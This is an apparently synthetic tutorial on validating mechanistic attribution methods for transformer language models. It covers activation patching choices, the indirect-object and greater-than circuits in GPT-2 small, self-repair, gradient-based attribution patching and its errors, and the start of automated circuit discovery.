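# Validating Mechanistic Attribution Methods on Transformer Language Models

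## What attribution methods trace and what their results can mean

A mechanistic attribution method assigns shares of responsibility for a language model's output to parts of the model, its input or its training data. Researchers need such methods because training sets the millions or billions of numbers that make up a network's weights without producing a description of what they do. The results come as scores, diagrams or ranked lists, and they are easy to over-interpret. A score can be a correct measurement and still not support the claim based on it. Checking an attribution therefore requires knowing both what the method measured and what someone claims the result shows.

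### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities.

Inside the network each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and every component then reads it and adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each token up to the current one, reads mostly from the tokens with high weights, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works at one position only.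 It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$, $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream once the heads have added their part. Over all layers the final state is a plain sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs wrote. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts that sum into logits.

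One can read each component's direct contribution off the sum, but each component also changes what later ones read, so a component with a small direct contribution can have a large total effect. Even a small model has many routes for these indirect effects. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses a wiring diagram of the model with 32,491 possible edges, which are connections along which one component reads another's output.

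### The families of method

Activation patching is the most direct approach. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and on a corrupted version that does not. The researcher then replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other, and the change in the output is the component's score. Gradient scores estimate these changes for all components at once, which saves most of the computation but introduces some error.

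Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, which is a subgraph of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Automated procedures find one by scoring connections and discarding those that seem unimportant. Other methods don't use whole components as units, since one concept may be spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a direction or subspace of the activations so that patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

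Attribution graphs start from a replacement model, in which sparse, more readable networks replace the original MLPs. For a single prompt, the graph shows how the active features of those networks influence one another and the answer. A last family of methods traces an output to sources outside the network, either passages of the prompt or training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys training-data attribution alongside circuits, although the first concerns where the weights came from and the second concerns how they produce an answer.

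### Two tasks in GPT-2 small

The examples from here on are two small behaviours of GPT-2 small. They are old examples, and the model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use them because many groups have analysed the same behaviours in the same weights, so new results can be compared with earlier ones. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests its method on exactly these two, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes both among its twelve GPT-2 tasks.

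In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt names two people, repeats one of the names and stops just before the other should appear. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical prompt ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

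Wang and colleagues' published circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its core finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads move that information to the end of the sentence and make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John", and the Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output. The other classes help detect the repetition, lower the correct name's logit, or take over when the main Name Movers are disabled. When the researchers fixed every head outside the circuit at an average value from prompts with three unrelated names, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They left the MLPs running throughout, so their account covers only the attention heads.

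The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible model should favour two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, score it by the probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > \text{YY}} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le \text{YY}} p_y$$

where YY is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of ending $y$. A model that put 85% on valid endings and 10% on invalid ones would score 75%. GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on average.

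To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed a corrupted prompt, in which the start year ends in 01, through chosen paths in the network. A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely then does the same for years after 01, which makes the output worse. The circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the four MLPs of layers 8 to 11. On their account, the heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence and MLPs 9, 10 and 11 make later years more likely, while MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the other three. When the circuit received the true prompt and the rest of the model received the corrupted one, the probability difference was 72.7%, roughly nine tenths of the original. With the inputs swapped, it fell to −36.6%.

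### Four claims of rising strength

Attribution papers make at least four different claims: that some information is present inside the model, that a component affects the output, that a set of components suffices for the behaviour, and that the model computes its answer by certain steps. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of the trouble in this field comes from using evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one.

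Reading information out of a model's activations is enough to show that it is present. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a property, such as the start year, from the activations. The probe should succeed on prompts it was not trained on and beat a sensible baseline. In the greater-than task, the start year is easy to find. Hanna and colleagues projected the input of MLP 8 onto two dimensions and found that the prompts were ordered by year.

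The model may not use the information a probe can read. The residual stream carries information forward whether or not a later component uses it, and a probe is itself a trained network that can pick up patterns the model's own weights ignore. In the greater-than study, deleting the dimensions in which the years lined up changed performance little, and erasing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The ordering of the years had looked like the mechanism, but it accounted for a modest part of the behaviour. The MLPs must still get the year from somewhere, since the cutoff moves with it, and the erasure may have missed a non-linear copy.

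A failed probe also doesn't prove that a component has no causal effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activation at one object's location could change the predicted count, although probes recovered the count poorly from such locations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count there with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. The task was a toy one, but the argument doesn't depend on images.

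Showing that a component affects the output requires an intervention, in which researchers change the component, hold fixed whatever the experimental design specifies, and measure the result. Replacing what MLP 10 sends directly to the logits with its value from the 01 prompt reduced GPT-2 small's performance on greater-than by 56%, so MLP 10 matters for that task. Such an effect is always relative to the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

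A missing effect is harder to interpret, because other components can compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Someone who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that the Name Mover Heads, which normally do most of the copying, contributed nothing. A large effect also doesn't show that a component is specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of whole components pass tests of necessity, but that removing them harms performance on other tasks as much as on their own.

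To test sufficiency, researchers reverse the experiment. They keep the candidate set, replace everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They call this quantity circuit faithfulness, and the 87% for IOI and the nine tenths for greater-than are examples. High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller IOI circuit without the backup heads and the heads that write against the answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness despite missing known parts. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. They agreed on random sets of heads, but on sets found by searching for disagreement they differed by as much as 3.09, against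 a starting logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails its hardest tests.

The strongest claim is that the model computes the answer by a specific series of steps. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because different procedures can give the same outputs. The claim needs evidence about the intermediate values. If a step passes on a certain quantity, changing that quantity alone should change the answer in the predicted way, and changing something else should not affect it. Part of the IOI analysis meets this standard. Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads that detect the repeated name pass on *where* it first occurred, not *which* name it is. Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching from sentences with a different name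 in the same position produced less than 8%. If the heads passed on the name instead, we would expect the reverse.

There is no comparable result for the central step of the greater-than circuit. Hanna and colleagues show that the MLPs raise later years, but not whether they do so by comparing numbers or by looking up a memorised list of later years for each start year. Prompts that give an event's end year and require its start year also activate the circuit, and GPT-2 small then wrongly favours later years. The experiments are strong evidence that GPT-2 small has a circuit that favours larger numbers after a year, but they do not show that it performs a comparison.

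### Four ways a result can fail

Each of these claims can go wrong for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, sorts the reasons into four. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network. Write $q$ for a question, $\mu$ for the mix of questions that matter, $\mathcal{E}$ for the class of explanations allowed, and $D$ for the error between the network's true answer and the answer $S_e(q)$ that explanation $e$ gives. The quality of an explanation is then its average error,

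$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\,D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\; S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

and lower is better. For a greater-than circuit, a question might be "what does the model output if everything outside this subgraph gets the 01 prompt?", the class might be all subgraphs of the 32,491 edges, and the error might be the lost probability difference.

Estimation error occurs when a method misses the best explanation in the class because it works from finite data and particular settings. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small while varying the sample of prompts, the way of averaging scores, the type of intervention, the estimator and the pruning rule. Only 464 edges appeared in total, which suggests some consistency. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, but hardly any appeared in nearly all of them. (The paper reports seven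 edges above 80% in its text, but its list of frequencies has four.) The most frequent edge, from MLP 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

Not all of that spread is estimation error, since different interventions measure different effects. Resampling only the prompts gives a clearer measure of that error. For Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and newer model, greater-than circuits from resampled data had a mean Jaccard index of 0.42, so two circuits of equal size would share about 59% of their edges. Better estimators can reduce this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested one on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. Its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from a standard gradient method, and often more stable, with about the same faithfulness.

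Misspecification occurs when even the best explanation in the allowed class fits badly, and more data can't fix it. Suppose a researcher looks for a single neuron that computes greater-than. A neuron's direct contribution to the logits is one fixed pattern over the vocabulary, scaled by its activation. A start year of 32 requires a pattern that steps up after 32, while a start year of 70 requires one that steps up after 70, and rescaling can't turn one pattern into the other. The search would still return a neuron, because one always has the highest score. Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron in MLP 10 computes greater-than, but the ten most important ones added together roughly compute it. The solution was to allow a wider class of explanations. A researcher can suspect misspecification when the best score remains poor.

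The opposite problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we set everything outside a candidate circuit to zero, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit does not settle the matter, because {A} and {B} are the same size. Forcing individual nodes to chosen values in the full network does distinguish the circuits. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but circuit {B} predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out circuit {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

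Greater-than would have this problem if MLP 9 and MLP 10 could each produce the whole step alone. Patching the direct contribution of either one hurts performance (by 28% and 56%), which is evidence against this. Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location, and those that shared no heads or no MLPs with theirs did very badly. However, they sampled these alternatives rather than searching for good ones. Chen and colleagues did search, on IOI, with a procedure that penalises any edge already in the first circuit. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 4.1%). Each circuit got every IOI prompt right with all other edges set to zero. They list such pairs for nine tasks, which do not include Greater-than.

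Researchers disagree about what low overlap means. Chen and colleagues take their pairs to be distinct mechanisms in one model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found differing circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, showed that the parts were largely interchangeable, and concluded that the circuits were different samples of one computation. If they are right, some apparent non-identifiability is only a difference in which of several equivalent edges a method happens to keep.

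The remaining failure is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the claim is about. The standard example is reading the start year with a probe and reporting that the model uses it, but the greater-than score allows a subtler mismatch. A model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference for every start year in the data set without comparing any years. Hanna and colleagues noticed this and added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. The constant model scores zero for nearly every start year, while GPT-2 small scores 6.0% and the circuit alone scores 8%. The circuit does better than the full model if the score is taken as a measure of skill, but the two-point difference is an error if the claim is that the circuit reproduces the model.

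## Setting up a patching test

In activation patching, the choice of prompts, direction of copying, replacement value and output measure can each affect which components look important.

### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The researcher stores the model's activations in the clean run and records its output in the corrupted run. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value and lets the model recompute everything after it.

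If we write $LD$ for the logit difference, the normalised effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The effect is then $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$, so the patch closes half the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Patching a head that lowers the logit difference can give an effect below 0. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because a late component often passes on what an earlier one supplied, and that contribution is then counted in both effects.

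When the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is small, so a small shift can produce a large score. With logit differences of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, a shift of 0.1 also scores 0.5. It is therefore worth reporting the raw gap and leaving out pairs on which the model fails the task.

Some patches have an effect we know in advance, which makes them useful for catching bugs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used one on Mamba-130M, a small language model that isn't a transformer. Only a final normalisation and the output matrix follow the last layer, so patching that layer's output at the position where the answer appears must have an effect of exactly 1, and it did. Any other number would have indicated a mistake, such as patching the wrong position.

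### Choosing the prompt pair

A patch can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that handle the landmark. If it is an Italian translation, patching finds components that handle the language and may miss those that recall the fact. Similarly, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about national leaders won't reveal a component that only encodes that the answer should be a country.

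The choice of corruption matters even within one task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They found only one of the three main Name Mover Heads, which write the answer. When they instead corrupted the first mentions of the two names, they found all three with nearly every variant of the method.

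The two prompts should also split into the same number of tokens. If one name takes one token and its replacement takes two, every later position shifts by one, and the patch copies one word's activation onto a different word. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches only for corruptions that keep the length fixed and excludes any example whose token counts differ.

An older way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. It needs no matching prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found that it can change the results. In GPT-2 XL, the peak MLP effect on factual recall was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping the subject. In GPT-2 small, noise made one of the Duplicate Token Heads appear to harm IOI performance, although the head normally helps.

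The likely reason is that noise breaks the later heads as well as removing information. The Name Movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name on clean IOI prompts, but under noise they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally control the Name Movers, had an effect of 1.04 under a name swap but only 0.49 under noise. Zhang and Nanda don't call every noise-based result an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. They recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable pair exists.

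### Restoring or corrupting an activation

The researcher can copy activations in either direction. Restoring, or denoising, puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting, or noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean one was necessary. The natural score for noising is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences that is lost. If the patch lowers the clean logit difference from 4 to 2.5, out of a gap of 6, the loss is $1.5/6 = 0.25$. The same component could score 0.5 in one direction and 0.25 in the other without either measurement being wrong.

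Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose the answer needs both A *and* B. Restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. If the answer needs only A *or* B, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works. A sweep that only restores or only corrupts single components can therefore miss every input to one kind of gate.

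Restoring a component can be sufficient to recover the output even if that component does only part of the computation. One toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its stored activation already includes the effect of the head. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted.

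A successful patch does not show that the component is the only route to the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about papers that patch a set of components and then call it "the" mechanism. Testing both directions helps, but anyone claiming that the component is necessary still has to specify how the rest of the network is allowed to respond.

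The experimenter also chooses how much to patch at once. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLP layers. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window evidently interact, so a window's score measures their joint effect, not the effect of the layer at its centre.

### Choosing the replacement value

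A paired prompt supplies a natural replacement for a component's activation. Many studies instead delete, or ablate, the component by setting its activation to zero or to its mean over a set of prompts. Zero is not necessarily neutral because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, there is no reason to expect a component's resting state to be zero.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in grammatical judgements, once with zeros and once with means, and correlated the resulting drops in performance. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for five models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The two methods gave similar results in the five models because average activations there were almost zero,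 which was often not the case in GPT-2. Checking zero ablation on Llama therefore gives little reason to trust it on GPT-2, where most of the classic circuits were found.

Mean ablation removes only what varies between the prompts in the reference set. If every prompt is an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence, the mean can still carry the information that a name comes next. A mean over ordinary text would remove that information too, so the ablation would also test whether the activation matters for predicting a name at all. The mean may also be a vector that no actual prompt produces.

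Resampling replaces the component's activation with its activation on another real prompt. If that prompt is the matched corrupted one, resampling removes only what differs between the pair. Unrelated text removes almost everything specific to the original prompt, but a single draw is noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts. On average these cancelled the ablated layer's contribution, but individual draws varied a good deal. The choice of replacement can also change which circuit a search recovers, so a paper needs to state which replacement it used and which prompts it came from.

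### Measuring the output

The logit difference is the usual metric because, apart from the final normalisation, it is the sum of the components' contributions. It is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. In IOI, a head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, which is appropriate if the aim is to study how the model chooses between them.

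The weakness of the logit difference is that a patch can raise it by lowering the wrong answer's logit. In the earlier example, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −2, so the model favoured the wrong name. A patch that only removed that preference would bring the difference to 0 and score $(0+2)/6 = 0.33$, even if it did not raise the right name's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two answers separately as well.

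Probability is easier to read but distorts the size of effects. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 27% to 73%. Probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's probability. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by swapping a name, the right name's average probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10, which normally suppresses the right name, scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and neither of the two suppressing heads was detected, though both were when they used the logit difference.

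Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one. For a clean distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and the effect of a patch is how far it reduces this distance from its value in the corrupted run. KL penalises a circuit that does better than the full model as well as one that does worse, which the logit difference does not. The cost is that it also registers changes that have nothing to do with the task, such as a shift between two irrelevant words.

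Accuracy is a poor measure for finding components because it changes only when the top answer changes. One head may appear solely responsible for moving the right name into first place, even though several others contributed most of the increase in its score. Once the model has run, computing several measures takes almost no extra time. When the results differ, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

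### When a real cause shows no effect

Even a well-designed patch can miss a component that contributes to the answer, because other components may compensate for its removal. The backup heads in IOI, which take over when the main Name Movers are removed, are an early example. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts. When they removed layer 18 in one example, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

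Detecting compensation by later components requires two measures of importance. A component's total effect is the change in the output when we replace its activation and let every later component respond. Its direct effect is the change when we make the same replacement but hold all later components at their original values, so that only what the component itself writes to the output can change the result. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, later components are compensating for the replacement.

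Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the comparison into a number:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the right answer's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablation removes all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

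*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found self-repair for individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to one artificial task. Compensation could cancel most of a head's effect on one token and almost none of it on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. We therefore can't correct for self-repair by scaling up every score by a fixed factor.

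Some of the compensation involves no backup component at all. Before the final logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the other components shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything that remains gets larger. If the scale is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and nothing else responds,

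$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the right-answer logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation changes the scale most, and they suggest avoiding it or holding the scale fixed during the ablation.

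A researcher can find which later components compensate by comparing their direct effects before and after the ablation. A backup contributes little in the intact run and more after the ablation. An erasing MLP's contribution is negative in the intact run and shrinks toward zero after the ablation, which means it was cancelling part of the head's output. For a finer test, path patching sends the altered activation to one chosen later component at a time to show which connection carries the response.

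Joint ablation then tests whether the suspected backup compensates for the head's removal. Suppose removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.2, removing B alone does nothing, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. If the two acted independently, removing both would lower it by only 0.2. The remaining 2.8 is the effect that either head can supply when the other is missing. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, so it makes sense to pick candidates from the direct effects before running joint ablations on anything larger.

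Comparing direct and total effects is also of limited use for the many early heads that work entirely through later ones. A component can affect the output directly only if it writes at the final token position. For these early heads, the researcher can measure an outcome closer to their function. In IOI, for instance, the researcher could measure the Name Movers' attention to the correct name instead of the logits.

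Self-repair also means that a head can produce the answer in the normal run without the model needing it, because another head replaces it after ablation. Anyone reporting a null result should specify whether they tested if the head produces the answer or if the model needs the head.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, counting each neuron once per position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a gradient.

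Let $m(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the run's inputs fixed. Patching changes $a$ to $a' = a+\delta$. A Taylor expansion gives the true effect as

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a) = \nabla m(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\nabla m(a)\cdot\delta$. One run on each prompt supplies $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so three passes score the whole network.

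*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the edges between components in the same way. Changing what component $u$ writes to the residual stream also changes what a later component $v$ reads, so the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the gradient at $v$'s input. For GPT-2 small, this takes three passes instead of more than 32,000 separate patches.

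The approximation fails when the output curves between the two activations. For example, when the input to a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, moves from 6 to −6, the output falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of about −0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is $0.0025\times(-12)\approx-0.03$, which is more than thirty times too small. This situation is common in transformers because the weight an attention head gives a token follows a sigmoid as that token's score varies and the other scores stay fixed. A head that attends almost entirely to one token can therefore have an estimated effect near zero even though patching it would have a large effect.

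The integrated gradients method instead averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. For the sigmoid, five evenly spaced points (4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8) have an average slope of 0.0837, which gives an estimate of −1.005, within about 1% of the true value.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which applies this idea to edges. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted input embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. This also solves a problem with KL divergence, because the blended inputs have non-zero gradients. On the clean run, KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

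Users of EAP-IG have several settings to report, including the number of steps, where in each step they take the gradient, and the path between the inputs. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) follows the original recommendation of five steps. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end, which makes the error shrink faster as steps increase and requires no extra computation. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path chosen using the gradients, because parts of the straight line can also be flat.

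EAP-IG is still an approximation, because blending the inputs changes every activation at once, while an exact patch changes one activation and affects only those computed from it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, also includes a variant that blends activations separately at each layer, which takes more computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the simpler input version still did best on average on that benchmark. All of these versions need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, so all the problems of choosing the pair apply to them too.

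AtP\* makes two more specific repairs. The first applies to the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. It recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after. This removes the saturated step from the approximation and adds less compute than two forward passes.

The other repair addresses cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the answer by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 5%, the estimate is $1.00-0.9975=0.0025$, a twentieth of the true effect. AtP\* repeats the calculation with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero and averages the absolute results. When it blocks the layer that carries the negative effect, the estimate rises to 1.00, and the neuron no longer looks negligible. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on Pythia-12B,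 this improved the rankings of some of the worst-ranked neurons. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since exact cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts.

### Checking fast scores against exact patches

The fast scores still need checking after these repairs. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared plain attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error ran from 7% of the range of true effects for greater-than in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual recall in Pythia-410M. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded rather than from the component's own activation function, so local corrections didn't help.

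Their remedy is to compute the second term of the Taylor expansion as well. The size of that term relative to the first gives a warning score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla m\cdot\delta|}$$

For the sigmoid at 6, $\tilde R$ is about 6, far above the 0.3 threshold for flagging a component. But adding the second term only moves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, when the true effect is −0.995. The warning works better here than the one-step correction. The same happened in a real model, where the correction raised the error on IOI in Pythia-410M from 22% to 47%. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%. On IOI in GPT-2, five steps reduced the error from 18% to 3%.

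In one test on Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. It also misses any neuron whose output is completely flat near the clean value, because both derivatives are zero there, so finding that neuron's effect requires a real patch.

Checking only the highest-scoring components with exact patching removes false positives, but it misses important components that the fast method ranked low. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a known part of the IOI circuit, has the seventh largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so checking only the top 20 would have missed it. Since the model has only 144 heads, it makes sense to patch them all.

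In a larger network, the check has to include a random sample of low-scoring components. Suppose there are 20,000 components, and we patch the top 200 and a random 300 of the rest. If none of the 300 has a large effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest do. But 1% of 19,800 is 198 components, so quite a few could still have large effects. Adding components whose scores are likely to be inaccurate also helps, such as those with a high $\tilde R$, a zero gradient, or an attention pattern that changes sharply between the prompts.

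To test more components at once, Kramár and colleagues patch large random subsets of them together, then compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test on the difference gives an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can still miss a head and its backup, because patching one without the other has little effect.

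The exact patches must use the same prompts, direction, replacement and output measure as the fast scores, or the comparison will mix approximation error with differences in what the two methods measure. If anything in the low-scoring sample has a large effect, the researcher should extend the exact patches further down the ranking before using the ranking to define a circuit. Zhang and Wang also mention Guided-AP, which estimates the fast method's systematic errors from a few exact patches and uses them to correct the remaining scores. The researcher must then keep some exact patches out of the fitting to test the corrected scores.

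## Scoring a recovered circuit

To get a circuit from a ranked list of component effects, the researcher has to decide which connections to keep. The researcher then measures how well the model works with only those connections.

### Finding a circuit

The best-known search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), deletes one edge at a time. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes it, the researcher chooses a computational graph of the model, a task and a threshold $\tau$. Working back from the output, ACDC replaces the activation an edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures the change in the output, often as KL divergence. If the change is smaller than $\tau$, ACDC deletes the edge, which stays corrupted for the rest of the search. The remaining edges are the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

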